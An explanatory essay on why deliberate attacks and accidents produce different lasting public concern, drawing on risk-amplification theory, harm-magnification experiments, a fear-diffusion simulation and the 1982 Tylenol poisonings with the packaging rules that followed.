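# Deliberate attacks, accidents and lasting public concern about a risk

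## Lasting concern about a risk, and what it attaches to

Public concern about a danger often has little to do with how much damage it has done. After some harmful events, people change their habits, legislatures pass laws and new agencies open, and the effects are still visible decades later. Other events kill as many people but fade from public discussion within months. Researchers in psychology, geography and political science have proposed explanations for the difference, including the novelty of the hazard, the amount of news coverage and the public's trust in the authorities. Another possible explanation is that people respond differently to harm that someone meant to cause.

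Suppose chlorine gas escapes from the plant room of a public swimming pool, and forty swimmers need hospital treatment. If a former employee opened a valve on purpose, this is a *deliberate attack*, an event in which someone meant to cause the harm. If the valve failed, it is an *accident*, a harmful event that nobody intended, even if negligence (a skipped inspection, say) helped to cause it. The injuries are the same in both cases. Which would the town remember longer? And would people come to fear former employees with grudges, chlorine, the company that made the valve, or the carelessness of whoever ran the pool?

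### From the event to its secondary effects

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, gave an influential account of why the response to an event can be out of proportion to its damage. They began by noting that technical analysts and the public weigh risks differently. Analysts usually define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths counts the same as one certain death. Most people also care whether they accepted the danger voluntarily, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could turn into a catastrophe. The *social amplification of risk* is the process by which media, conversation and institutions make the response to an event larger or smaller than its direct damage would suggest.

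The process starts with what Kasperson and colleagues call a risk event, such as an accident or the discovery of a polluted site. A few people experience it directly. Everyone else learns of it through "amplification stations", which are the scientists who assess the danger, the agencies that manage it, news media, campaigning groups, opinion leaders, friends and colleagues. Each station selects part of the information it receives, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a new version, so it can amplify the risk both when it receives the information and when it passes it on. A large volume of information raises concern, even when the coverage is accurate. Open disputes between experts, dramatic presentation, and symbols such as the mushroom cloud that nuclear energy brings to mind also raise concern. Reassurance may do little to reduce it, and Kasperson and colleagues cite Alvin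 Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect to news coverage. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling made the risk seem greater.

People then respond by falling back on mental shortcuts and on their values. Political groups take up the danger as an issue, and their members' views harden. People also judge what the event implies about the future, and they may begin to avoid a place or product that has acquired a stigma. These reactions have secondary effects: lost sales, lower property values, higher insurance costs, new regulation, lasting attitudes, and sometimes lower acceptance of other technologies. People react to these effects in turn, and the consequences spread from the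 victims to the company responsible and then to its whole industry. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of a Swiss recall of 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25 per cent.

Decision Research's *Terrorism* sketches a similar sequence that can follow an attack. Fear keeps people away from the affected area, which prompts more coverage, which deepens the fear. Eventually consumers buy less from the area, workers ask for higher wages to go there and investors demand higher returns. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not measure how strong each link is.

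The public response can also be smaller than the damage would suggest. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation. Their examples include indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all serious, well-documented hazards that drew relatively little public interest at the time. By contrast, Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, singled out low-level radiation as a field where events that experts rate as minor arouse especially strong concern.

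The 1988 article acknowledges that it offers a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaves open whether the framework would ever predict which events the public would react to. It also rejects the idea of a "true" risk that society then distorts, which leaves "amplification" without a fixed baseline. Comparing two events with similar direct damage partly avoids this problem, because the damage cannot then explain a difference in the response.

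The framework is also limited because it grew out of accidents and pollution. The article mentions sabotage and terrorism only as possible results of public alarm, not as events that set it off. Slovic and Weber (2002) later applied the framework to deliberate harm in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*. Their examples of events with very large indirect effects include the cyanide poisonings of Tylenol capsules, the September 11 attack on the World Trade Center and the anthrax deaths of 2001, alongside the Bhopal chemical accident and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. These examples show that both attacks and accidents can have such effects, but not how much intent adds to them.

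### Signal value

The response depends partly on what people think will happen next. Kasperson and colleagues used the concept of an event's *signal value*, from the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1987 work, to describe what people learn from the event about the chance of further, perhaps worse, harm of the same kind. A train wreck may kill many people yet cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people regard railways as familiar and well understood. But a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause great concern if people conclude that nobody fully understands or controls the system. The classic example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

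The number of deaths in an accident can matter little to public concern, because even an accident that hurts no one can change how likely people think the next one is. If 100 plants of a new type are running, and people put the chance of a serious accident at one in 10,000 per plant per year, they expect about one accident a century. If an accident happens in the first year, they may revise the chance to one in 1,000 and expect one a decade. The expected harm has then risen tenfold, whether or not the accident hurt anyone. One more train wreck hardly changes people's estimate, because the record of train wrecks is already long.

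An event can have high signal value without causing any new injury. People may infer that managers are concealing a danger when a regulator resigns over a matter of conscience, or that experts do not understand the hazard when scientists dispute the validity of a health study. These inferences are as much about the competence and honesty of those in charge as about the hazard itself.

Research on perceived risk helps predict which hazards produce strong signals. Slovic and Weber describe surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on many characteristics. Statistical analysis condensed these characteristics into two main factors. "Dread risk" combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of harm and benefit. "Unknown risk" combines novelty, delayed effects and dangers that people cannot observe. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the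 more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic and Weber expected the September 11 and anthrax attacks to score at the extreme of both factors, though they knew of no study that had tested this.

They also pointed out that terrorism, unlike an accident, involves an "intelligent and motivated opponent". A saboteur might look for another way in after the town locks the plant room, so past attacks are a weaker guide to the next attack than past valve failures are to the next valve failure.

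### Focusing events and three measures of durability

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term *focusing event* in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws the attention of people in and around government to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition that Thomas Birkland, a co-author, gave in 1997. By that definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular area or community, or reveals possible future harm to one, and policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time.

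Birkland used the term *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much an event will change. School shootings in the United States attract much attention but seldom lead to new policy, because each side of a bitter dispute fills the debate with its own account of the problem. The Exxon Valdez spill, however, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, so the theory, like the amplification framework, started from events that nobody intended. He turned to aviation security after September 11.

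Attention in the weeks after an event is easy to find. *Durable concern* is concern still visible years later, and there are three places to look for it:

- **Opinion:** what people tell pollsters they worry about.
- **Behaviour:** whether they still fly, buy the product or visit the place.
- **Institutions:** the laws, budgets, agencies and inspection routines that the event left behind.

Worry about a risk, behaviour and the law may not change together. Five years after the sabotage at the pool, a survey might find residents no more worried about chlorine than people in the next town. Yet attendance might still be a fifth lower, partly because families found other things to do on Saturdays, and a national law might require locks and gas alarms in every plant room. Anyone who looked only at the survey would conclude that the town had got over the attack. Residents could also stay frightened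 but go on swimming because there is no other pool, while parliament does nothing.

Opinion may be the first to fade. In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, realises what a solution would cost, and loses interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with the activity of government organisations, and found that the activity peaked with concern or immediately after it. An agency founded at that peak can easily outlive the alarm. Its survival is imperfect evidence of concern, though, because agencies also persist through habit and the interests of their staff. New laws are ambiguous evidence too. DeLeo and colleagues caution that many laws passed after a disaster merely add money to existing programmes, without much thought about what went wrong.

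### Four objects of concern

The *object of concern* is what people worry about after an event. They may worry about the attacker and anyone who might do the same, or about the *instrument*, meaning the weapon, material, technology or tool through which the harm occurred. The other two main possibilities are the *supplier*, meaning the company or institution that made or provided the instrument, and the body that should have prevented the harm but failed.

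The remedy people want depends on what their concern attaches to. At the pool, swimmers worried about attackers would want background checks on staff, and those worried about chlorine gas would want it banned from public buildings. Swimmers who blamed the supplier would sue the manufacturer for selling a valve that anyone could open, and those who blamed the town would want the manager who never changed the locks to resign. After the accidental leak, there is no attacker to worry about, but the other three concerns remain.

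What public concern attaches to depends partly on which explanation people accept. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* summarises the political scientist Deborah Stone's division of such explanations into accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. Stone's accidental causes are matters of fate or luck, for which nobody is at fault, so her category is narrower than "accident" in the sense defined above. A valve failure after skipped inspections would fit her inadvertent category, as a case of carelessness. Her intentional causes cover anyone who knowingly did harm, including companies that chose profit over pollution control. People can therefore blame a supplier as well as the attacker if they believe that the supplier knew of the danger and sold the product anyway.

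Officials also have a stake in where the blame falls. DeLeo and colleagues note that those responsible for a problem can shift the blame from human failure to chance by presenting a disaster as unforeseeable. After an attack, they can also blame the attacker.

The same ambiguity arises when the instrument is an AI system. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, an analysis of incident reports by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, separates intentional harms, including misuse, from unintentional ones, such as AI failures. An *AI-assisted attack*, one that people plan or carry out with help from an AI system, counts as misuse. This classification does not show whether the public will worry about the attacker, about AI or about the company that supplied the system.

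### Two rival expectations

One might expect intent to strengthen concern and direct it at the attacker. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that people tend to judge the same damage as larger when someone caused it on purpose, an effect called *harm magnification*. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009), an essay on responses to terrorism, argues that alarm lasts much longer after a terrorist attack than after other disasters. Somebody can eventually sound the "all clear" after a storm or a chemical leak, but not after a terrorist attack, because the people behind it may strike again. The essay draws on surveys and simulations by Burns and Slovic, whose results are consistent with this argument.

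After a deliberate attack, concern is likely to attach to the culprit rather than the equipment, because the culprit explains the event. A swimmer who learns that a former employee opened the valve has little reason to distrust valves in general, and the police and newspapers can focus on the attacker. If so, lasting concern should depend heavily on *attribution*, the finding of who carried out the attack. The arrest of a lone saboteur should bring relief, while an attacker who escapes or belongs to a larger movement should leave people uneasy for years.

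The rival expectation is that an accident creates lasting concern by showing that the technology itself is unsafe. Everyone at the pool was trying to prevent a leak, and it happened anyway. No arrest can remove the danger, and hundreds of other pools may have the same valve. Concern attaches to the instrument, its supplier and the inspectors, and it can persist as long as the technology is in use. This is the reasoning behind signal value, and it also fits how one company's mishap can damage a whole industry.

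Both arguments have weak points. People can also learn from a deliberate attack how much harm one person can do with an instrument, and the next attacker needs only the same access. After an accident, engineers can sometimes find and replace the faulty part, so people can know that the danger has passed. A familiar technology can also have repeated accidents without anyone concluding that it is unsafe, as the train wreck example shows, so the argument from accidents is strongest for new or poorly understood technologies.

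The two expectations conflict most when an attack uses an unfamiliar instrument. If intent directs concern at the attacker, people should largely not blame the instrument. If concern depends on novelty instead, they should come to fear the instrument almost as they would after an accident. Attacks and accidents also differ in deaths, news coverage and familiarity, so a fair test has to compare each attack with accidents in the same field.

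This disagreement matters for AI because some people hope that a limited disaster would serve as a "warning shot" and prompt governments to act. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers several candidates, including cyber misuse that affects critical infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives a reason, arguing that people will take a disaster as a warning about AI only if they already have some idea of what such a disaster would mean. Both papers discuss events that had not yet happened, but if they are right, what people worry about after an AI-assisted attack will depend partly on what they believed about AI beforehand. Those who thought of AI as an ordinary tool will mostly see the attack as a crime.

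## Experiments and models comparing intended with unintended harm

Researchers can describe the same damage to two groups of people and change only the cause, which is impossible with real attacks and accidents. Experiments have used lost wages, a dried-up river and a disaster at a theme park.

### The company and the river

Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske, psychologists at Princeton University, reported a series of tests for harm magnification in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). In the first, 80 people read about a profit-sharing company whose chief executive made a poor investment, which cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose so that his staff would work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount either way, but according to Scientific American, people who read that he had meant it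 rated the harm 39 per cent higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

That difference need not be an error, because losing money to a boss's plan may really be worse than losing it to bad luck, and readers could have been counting the betrayal as part of the harm. Ames and Fiske therefore tested damage that could be measured in dollars. In one study, 55 people read about a town that had run short of water, then watched a list of costs flash up on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total, which was $2,862. People who thought that nobody had intended the shortage estimated $2,753 on average. Those who had read that a man diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120, 79 per cent too high.

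The list of costs provides a fixed baseline, which research on the social amplification of risk lacks. Estimates of unintended harm were off by only about $100, so the error lies in the estimates of intended harm. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes two further checks. Ames and Fiske offered money for accurate answers, and the overestimate remained, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. They also gave participants a separate space for punitive damages, in case people were inflating the total to fine the culprit, but participants still overstated the damage itself.

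The river study is weaker evidence about accidents than it first appears, because accounts of its comparison story differ. Scientific American describes an accidental diversion of the river, but the Association for Psychological Science describes a drought, as does *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a psychology blog's account of the research. If it was a drought, the experiment compared sabotage with a natural event. The company study, with its blundering executive, is closer to a comparison of an attack with an accident. The costs also appeared only briefly, so participants had to rely on an impression. After a real attack, people can usually look up the number of dead, and intent may do less to distort their sense of a widely reported figure.

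### The wish to blame

Ames and Fiske argue that people who see a deliberate wrong want to punish it, and exaggerate the damage to build a case against the wrongdoer. In some of the studies, they measured how much participants wanted to blame, condemn and punish the person responsible, then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that tests whether one variable accounts for the link between two others. If intent raises harm estimates only because it makes people want to blame, intent should no longer predict the estimates once the analysis controls for that wish. Ames and Fiske found this result and called it full mediation. They could not run the analysis on the drought story because nobody was to blame for the lack of rain.

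Mediation analysis cannot establish whether the desire to blame comes before the perception of greater damage, though. People might want to blame someone more because the damage already seems larger to them. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews evidence that severity can influence blame in this way. When the harm was severe, observers inferred more carelessness, and they imposed stiffer penalties even after researchers controlled for that inference.

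This also complicates comparing attacks with accidents, since a very destructive accident tends to look like somebody's fault. Kupfer et al. describe studies by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people judged a side effect that harmed the environment to be intentional, but not one that helped it. A company that pollutes a river while pursuing profit may therefore face some of the anger that people direct at a saboteur.

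Two years later, the Princeton researchers Ames and Fiske (2015) looked for more direct evidence that people want to blame. In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, they borrowed methods for measuring motivation in animals, which cannot report what they want. In one experiment, participants more often chose to blame, condemn and punish over other appealing activities after an intentional harm than after an unintentional one. Another experiment measured how hard, how fast and how long people kept at it. These results make it more plausible that people actively want to blame, and do not merely agree that the culprit deserves it when asked in a questionnaire.

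Blame may still not be the whole explanation. Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher, in *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, asked people to predict reactions to pleasant and unpleasant videos. Participants expected stronger reactions when they had chosen the video themselves than when a computer had picked it at random, even for pleasant videos, where there was no harm to blame anyone for. People may assume that chosen acts affect others more. That could account for part of the company result, though it is harder to see how it would add $2,000 to a list of prices.

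*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports that judges and attorneys also magnify intended harm, despite their training. It raises the possibility that they are partly right, because deliberate harm can add a "symbolic" injury to the physical one. In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, Black and White participants rated the harm of cultural appropriation at 4.49 on average when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 in a control group and 2.32 when the intentions were good. People may likewise judge an accident less harmful when it happens in a project they consider worthwhile.

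### Pain that does not wear off

In all these experiments, people judged harm that had happened to someone else. Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, tested whether intent also changes what victims feel. They recruited 48 people, excluded five and gave the others electric shocks to the wrist, at a voltage each person had found very uncomfortable. An accomplice of the experimenters, posing as the participant's partner in the next room, chose whether the participant would receive a shock or a harmless task of comparing musical tones.

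In the intentional condition, the partner chose the shock. In the unintentional condition, the partner chose the tones, but the participant knew that the computer had secretly reversed the choices, so a shock followed. Participants rated the intended shocks 3.62 on average on a seven-point scale and the unintended ones 3.00, although the two groups had rated the practice shocks about the same. Surprise could not explain the difference, because participants in both groups could see on a screen what was coming.

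The change over time is more relevant to lasting concern. People got used to the unintended shocks and rated them as less painful in later rounds, but their ratings of the intended shocks did not decline in this way. The experiment was small and covered only three rounds of shocks, so it is weak evidence about public fear over years. It does suggest that intent can affect how quickly a reaction fades as well as how strong it is at first. Gray suggested to the Harvard Gazette (2008) that feeling the two kinds of harm differently may be adaptive. One possible reason is that someone who hurts another person on purpose may be more likely to do it again than someone who does so by accident. The extra pain would then signal future harm, much as an alarming event does for a community.

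### The theme-park survey

William Burns and Paul Slovic studied public disasters rather than individual wrongs. Their survey, the basis of *Predicting and Modelling Public Response to a Terrorist Strike* (2010), used 16 hypothetical scenarios at a theme park near San Diego. They randomly assigned local university students to different scenarios and asked them how dangerous the situation seemed and what they would do during and after it.

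The scenarios described an explosion or the release of an infectious disease, caused by terrorism or something else. The victims were tourists or government officials, and there were 0, 15 or 495 casualties. Some of the terrorists died in the attack and others did not, and they aimed either to free prisoners or only to spread fear. Some of the other incidents involved negligence, and some were intentional crimes.

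The answers depended most on whether the event was terrorism and whether it involved an explosion or a disease. Suicide or negligence had the next largest influence, followed by motive and then the identity of the victims. The number of casualties made little difference once Burns and Slovic had accounted for the other factors.

The result partly supports both rival expectations about lasting concern. Terrorism mattered a great deal, as one would expect if people respond to malice, but so did the instrument. The terrorism effect is not purely an effect of intent, because some of the students who read about something other than terrorism read about a deliberate crime. The difference between a crime and an unintended event counted as part of motive, which ranked lower. Students may have reacted more to what terrorism implies, such as an organisation that could strike again, than to the intent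 to harm. If so, a lone poisoner or a vengeful employee might cause much less alarm than a terrorist who does the same damage.

Ames and Fiske's participants thought that intended harm was larger, but the weak effect of casualties suggests that this harm magnification adds little to fear. Intent would then have to increase fear in another way, most likely by changing what people expect to happen next. This is only an inference, because the two studies measured different things. Students who read about 495 casualties may also have had no other figure to compare it with, whereas news audiences compare one disaster with another.

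### A simulated city of one million

The survey could not show how fear would change over time, so Burns and Slovic (2008), in *The Diffusion of Fear*, built a computer model of a city with one million adults. They simulated the six months after each of three events at the theme park: an anthrax attack, a bomb attack and the accidental explosion of a propane tank. Each event put 1,000 people in danger and killed 500 of them.

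In the model, deaths and the nature of the event set off an investigation, which attracts television coverage that makes residents aware of the danger. Their sense of risk then depends on how intense the investigation appears. News and conversation move people from their normal state to being "concerned", and then to being "fearful". Support groups and officials calm people down, with a delay of three days in the standard version. Fear feeds back into the investigation and the coverage, so the reaction can grow.

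Each event has a risk signal between 0 and 1. Burns and Slovic set it at 1 for anthrax, 0.8 for the bomb and 0.3 for the propane explosion, using the survey and conversations with emergency workers. They set the length of the investigation at 60, 30 and 10 days. The investigation then grows each day by

(0.1 × casualties + 0.85 × risk signal + 0.05 × fear) × (free resources ÷ delay)

Casualties and fear also run from 0 to 1 here. The casualty value reaches its maximum at 100 deaths, which the model passes within the first day in all three events, so the other 400 deaths add nothing. At that point, if hardly anyone is fearful yet, the first bracket works out as follows:

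| | Anthrax attack | Bomb attack | Propane accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties: 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Risk signal: 0.85 × 1, 0.8 or 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.255 |
| Fear: 0.05 × 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.355 |
| Length of investigation | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Still fearful after two months | 44% | 24% | 20% |

With all 100 units of investigative resources free and a delay of one day, the bomb investigation would grow at 78 points a day and the propane investigation at 35.5. Widespread fear would change the scores by at most 0.05. A bomb that killed nobody would score 0.68, almost twice as much as a propane explosion that killed 500. If the anthrax had killed five people, as the actual anthrax letters of 2001 did, its score would drop only from 0.95 to 0.855.

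In the simulated anthrax attack, more than 85 per cent of the city's residents are afraid within days. Two months later, television coverage has fallen below 5 per cent of its maximum, but 44 per cent of residents are still afraid. Fear peaks at about the same level after the bomb but subsides faster.

### What produces the difference

Burns and Slovic conclude that attacks cause considerably more fear than the accident, but much of that difference comes from the values they put into the model. The bomb and the propane explosion have the same number of deaths, the same time to death and the same delay before help arrives. They differ only in the risk signal and the length of the investigation, and the researchers chose both values. Intent does not appear in the equations. If Burns and Slovic had given the propane explosion the bomb's signal of 0.8 and its 30-day investigation, the two curves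 would have been identical. The simulation therefore shows what would follow if attacks sent stronger signals than accidents. The evidence that they do comes from the survey and the researchers' judgement.

The results are also less informative about intent than about how long it takes to find an explanation. After two months the two attacks are 20 percentage points apart, while the bomb and the accident differ by only four. Burns and Slovic attribute the gap between the attacks largely to the length of the investigation, meaning the time until officials can say something definite about causes and consequences. Each day the investigation loses one sixtieth of its intensity after the anthrax attack, one thirtieth after the bomb and a tenth after the propane explosion. If nothing renewed it, more than a third of the intensity would remain after 60 days for the anthrax attack, about a seventh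 for the bomb and almost none for the propane explosion.

Accidents can take longer to investigate than attacks. Engineers can take more than a year to explain an air crash, while police sometimes arrest a bomber on the day of the attack. Burns and Slovic did not simulate an accident with a 60-day investigation, but their equations imply that such an accident would keep people afraid for longer than the propane explosion did.

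The propane tank is also a poor stand-in for accidents in general. Burns and Slovic explain the mild reaction by noting that people know propane tanks well and emergency crews are skilled at dealing with them. They add that outrage may be extensive if negligence is involved. A leak from a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory should be assigned a higher signal, perhaps as high as the bomb's. The model compares an unfamiliar attack and a fairly familiar attack with a very familiar accident. It lacks an accident with an unfamiliar technology, which would best separate the effect of intent from the effect of novelty.

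The model also largely assumes that fear rises rapidly but falls slowly, although Cato Unbound presents this as a finding of the simulations. The model adjusts residents' sense of risk over three hours when the investigation appears 50 points more intense than that sense, and over seven days when it appears 50 points less intense. The assumption is reasonable, but the simulation does not test it.

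Burns and Slovic found some support for their model in a national survey taken two months after September 11. In the survey, 21 per cent of people were very afraid and 23 per cent somewhat afraid, which together match the model's figure of 44 per cent. They warn that the two figures may not measure fear in the same way. This is also only one comparison, it involves a different kind of attack on a different scale, and a model with so many adjustable numbers could match the survey by chance.

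The authorities' response can matter as much as the type of event. In Burns and Slovic's model, 62 per cent of the city was still fearful two months after the anthrax attack when help took five days to arrive instead of the standard three. When help took one day, the figure was 20 per cent, the same as for the propane accident with the standard delay. The model does not include public trust in leaders, although Burns and Slovic expected it to affect both fear and people's willingness to follow warnings.

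### Fear without an object

In the harm magnification studies, people made their judgements minutes after reading a story, and they did not estimate the cost of the drought again a year later. The simulation covers only six months, and its number of fearful people falls towards a target of 100,000 that Burns and Slovic chose, so it cannot show whether concern would eventually disappear. It also does not include elections, laws or budgets.

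Most of the experiments also concern wrongs committed by one person. Yonas (2025) notes in *Prioritizing Intent in Judgments of Intergroup and Intragroup Harms* that moral psychologists often study harm between individuals but rarely ask how the same processes work between groups. People may judge an attack by a foreign state or a political movement differently from the way they judge a boss cheating his staff.

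These studies also measure how much people fear or condemn an event much better than what they fear afterwards. The man who diverted the river presumably used some equipment, but the published results do not cover whether readers came to distrust that equipment or thought the town should have guarded its water. A "fearful" resident of the simulated city might be afraid of terrorists, anthrax or theme parks, and the model would count all three the same way.

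## The Tylenol poisonings of 1982

For years after Tylenol capsules were poisoned in Chicago, the effects were visible in sales figures, share prices and regulations. Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol), was the best-selling pain reliever in the United States in 1982. On 29 September Mary Kellerman, a 12-year-old from the Chicago suburbs, died after taking an Extra-Strength capsule that contained potassium cyanide. Six other people in the area died over the next few days, including three members of the Janus family who had all taken capsules from one bottle.

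At first nobody suspected the medicine. In Chicago magazine's oral history of the case, a firefighter recalls that seeing Tylenol on the girl's list of medications did not seem odd, because "everybody in the world took Tylenol". Then a public health nurse noticed that six capsules were missing from the Januses' new bottle, and a toxicologist found cyanide in some of the remaining capsules. The reporter Chuck Goudie told the broadcaster WTTW that police cars and ambulances drove through the suburbs at sunset, warning people about Tylenol over loudspeakers.

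### From one batch to a nationwide recall

Officials first had to rule out an accident at the factory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected both plants involved. Its commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes Jr., explained the findings to a House subcommittee on 15 October, in testimony kept in a bill file of the Alaska State Legislature (1983). The plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, had made the capsules months apart, yet all the deaths occurred around Chicago within days of each other. The amount of cyanide varied from capsule to capsule. Cyanide begins to damage a gelatin capsule after six or seven days, and these capsules had only started to deteriorate, so someone must have filled them recently. Hayes concluded that someone had tampered with the capsules after they left the factories, most likely in the shops.

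Johnson & Johnson, which made Tylenol through a subsidiary, widened its recall in steps. It withdrew one batch nationwide on 30 September and a second on 1 October, along with all Extra-Strength capsules in greater Chicago. It did not tell retailers across the country to remove every Tylenol capsule until 5 October, after a man in Oroville, California, fell ill from a bottle containing strychnine. The recall covered about 31 million bottles.

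FDA staff tested more than 1.5 million capsules and found one more poisoned bottle, also in the Chicago area. By mid-October the agency had received over 150 reports of deaths or illnesses from around the country but could not link any further cases to contaminated Tylenol. There were also hundreds of copycat incidents involving other medicines and products. Some towns discouraged trick-or-treating that Halloween, and grocers reported that candy sales had fallen by more than 20 per cent. Painkillers and candy have little in common except that a stranger can tamper with both, so people evidently feared the poisoner and possible imitators more than they feared acetaminophen.

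### Customers returned while the killer stayed free

According to Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983), the brand's share of the painkiller market fell from 35 per cent to 7 per cent after the deaths. In a poll, most Tylenol users said they would probably never go back to the capsules. Yet a year later the brand had regained more than 80 per cent of its former share. Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) similarly puts the share at 37 per cent before the crisis, 7 per cent during it and 30 per cent a year later.

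The poll and the sales figures are compatible because the poll asked about capsules, while the market share covers the whole brand. Johnson & Johnson had offered to exchange capsules for tablets, so a nervous customer could give up the capsules and stay with Tylenol. The company also cut prices heavily when the capsules returned, so the recovery partly reflects discounts. Harm magnification may have made the seven deaths seem worse than seven accidental deaths would have, but most of the customers who had avoided the brand still returned within a year.

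This is surprising because the police never caught the killer. If lasting concern depended mainly on attribution, an attacker still at large should have kept buyers uneasy for years. The task force once had more than 140 investigators, according to the Daily Herald's *Can new technology solve 30-year-old Tylenol murders?*. Their main suspect, James Lewis, had sent Johnson & Johnson a letter demanding $1 million to "stop the killing". He went to prison for extortion, but he always denied the murders and prosecutors never charged him with them. He died in 2023. CBS News found from police records that police in Arlington Heights, where the Januses lived, were still collecting DNA samples in 2020.

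The latest lead came in September 2026. ABC News' *Idaho case may be connected to the 1982 Tylenol murders, officials say* (2026) reports that detectives in Idaho had identified a man who killed himself with cyanide in a Boise church more than 40 years earlier. The man, Mathew Francis Betkouski, had worked in drugstores and talked about a "perfect crime". Photographs show that he was in the Chicago area a year before the poisonings, but not that he was there when they happened, and the cyanide in his desk was a different compound from the one the killer used. Chicago police have not said whether they consider him a suspect, and the case remains open.

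Sealed packaging may have given customers some of the reassurance that an arrest would have provided. Unlike an arrest, a seal offers some protection against copycats as well as the original poisoner, and customers can check it themselves. Johnson & Johnson announced a triple-sealed package on 11 November, 43 days after the first deaths. HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) describes its three layers: a box with glued flaps, a plastic seal around the cap and neck of the bottle, and a foil seal under the cap. The effect of the seals is hard to separate from that of the discounts and the exchange offer, since they all came within weeks of each other.

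Johnson & Johnson's stock-market value fell more than the recovery in sales would suggest. Klein (2021), in *Brand Names*, puts the loss at $2 billion, or more than 20 per cent, almost ten times the direct cost of the recall and litigation. Klein compares this with an accident, the food poisoning at the Jack-in-the-Box restaurant chain, which cut that company's value by more than 30 per cent, or over twice its direct costs. Jack-in-the-Box lost a larger share of its value, but it depended on a single brand, while Johnson & Johnson sold many other products. The attack did more damage relative to direct costs, although neither measure isolates the effect of intent.

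*The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (Mitchell, 1989) found that Johnson & Johnson's losses also far exceeded those it shared with other makers of pain relievers. Investors apparently thought the Tylenol name had lost value, even though the poisoner could have chosen any brand of capsule. A company can therefore suffer large losses from an attack even if no one blames it.

### Sixteen years of packaging rules

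Before the poisonings, no federal rule required packaging to reveal tampering, which Hayes told Congress had been "uncommon and sporadic". The FDA published such a rule on 5 November 1982, five weeks after the first deaths. It required most medicines sold without a prescription to come in packaging with a seal or other barrier that would be visibly damaged if someone opened it. The exemptions included insulin, toothpaste and medicines for the skin.

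The drug industry helped to write the standard. Within days of the deaths, Hayes had asked the industry's trade association to set up a task force, and a technical committee reviewed possible designs on 7 and 11 October. Cook County, which includes Chicago, had already passed its own packaging ordinance. Hayes warned that conflicting state and local laws could make it impractical to sell medicines nationally, which manufacturers had an interest in avoiding. The speed of the rule is therefore evidence of commercial interest as well as public alarm.

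Congress made it a federal crime to tamper with consumer products in the Federal Anti-Tampering Act of October 1983, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tampering With Consumer Products* describes as a response to the Chicago deaths. President Reagan used the occasion to promote a much broader crime bill (Reagan Library, 1983). The first person sentenced under the Act, Stella Nickell, received two 90-year terms in 1988, according to Pharmacy Times' *Changes in the Law Result From OTC Drug Product Tampering*. She had put cyanide in Excedrin capsules in 1986 for insurance money, killing her husband and a stranger.

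Another woman, Diane Elsroth, died in 1986 in Westchester County, New York, after taking poisoned Tylenol. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling the capsules and replaced them with caplets, solid capsule-shaped tablets it had introduced in 1984. The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) notes that every known death from a contaminated nonprescription drug had involved hard gelatin capsules, whose two halves a poisoner can pull apart and put back together. In 1989 the agency required manufacturers to use two protective features for such capsules, unless they sealed the halves together.

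Those requirements failed in 1991, when three people in Washington State took counterfeit Sudafed capsules containing cyanide and two of them died. The packaging had met the rules, and the signs of tampering were obvious. The fake capsules were too large and lacked the Sudafed name, and someone had cut the foil behind them. Nine years after the Chicago poisonings, at least some customers no longer checked. The three victims are weak evidence about the public as a whole, though, because customers who noticed a cut seal and returned the box would not appear in the record.

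The FDA considered banning hard capsules but decided against it. *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) argues that a ban might make people careless about other medicines and would remove a form that many find easier to swallow. Instead, the agency required manufacturers to seal all such capsules and to replace "tamper-resistant" on labels with "tamper-evident", since no package can keep out a determined poisoner. The rule did not cover vitamins and other supplements. The current electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still requires sealed capsules.

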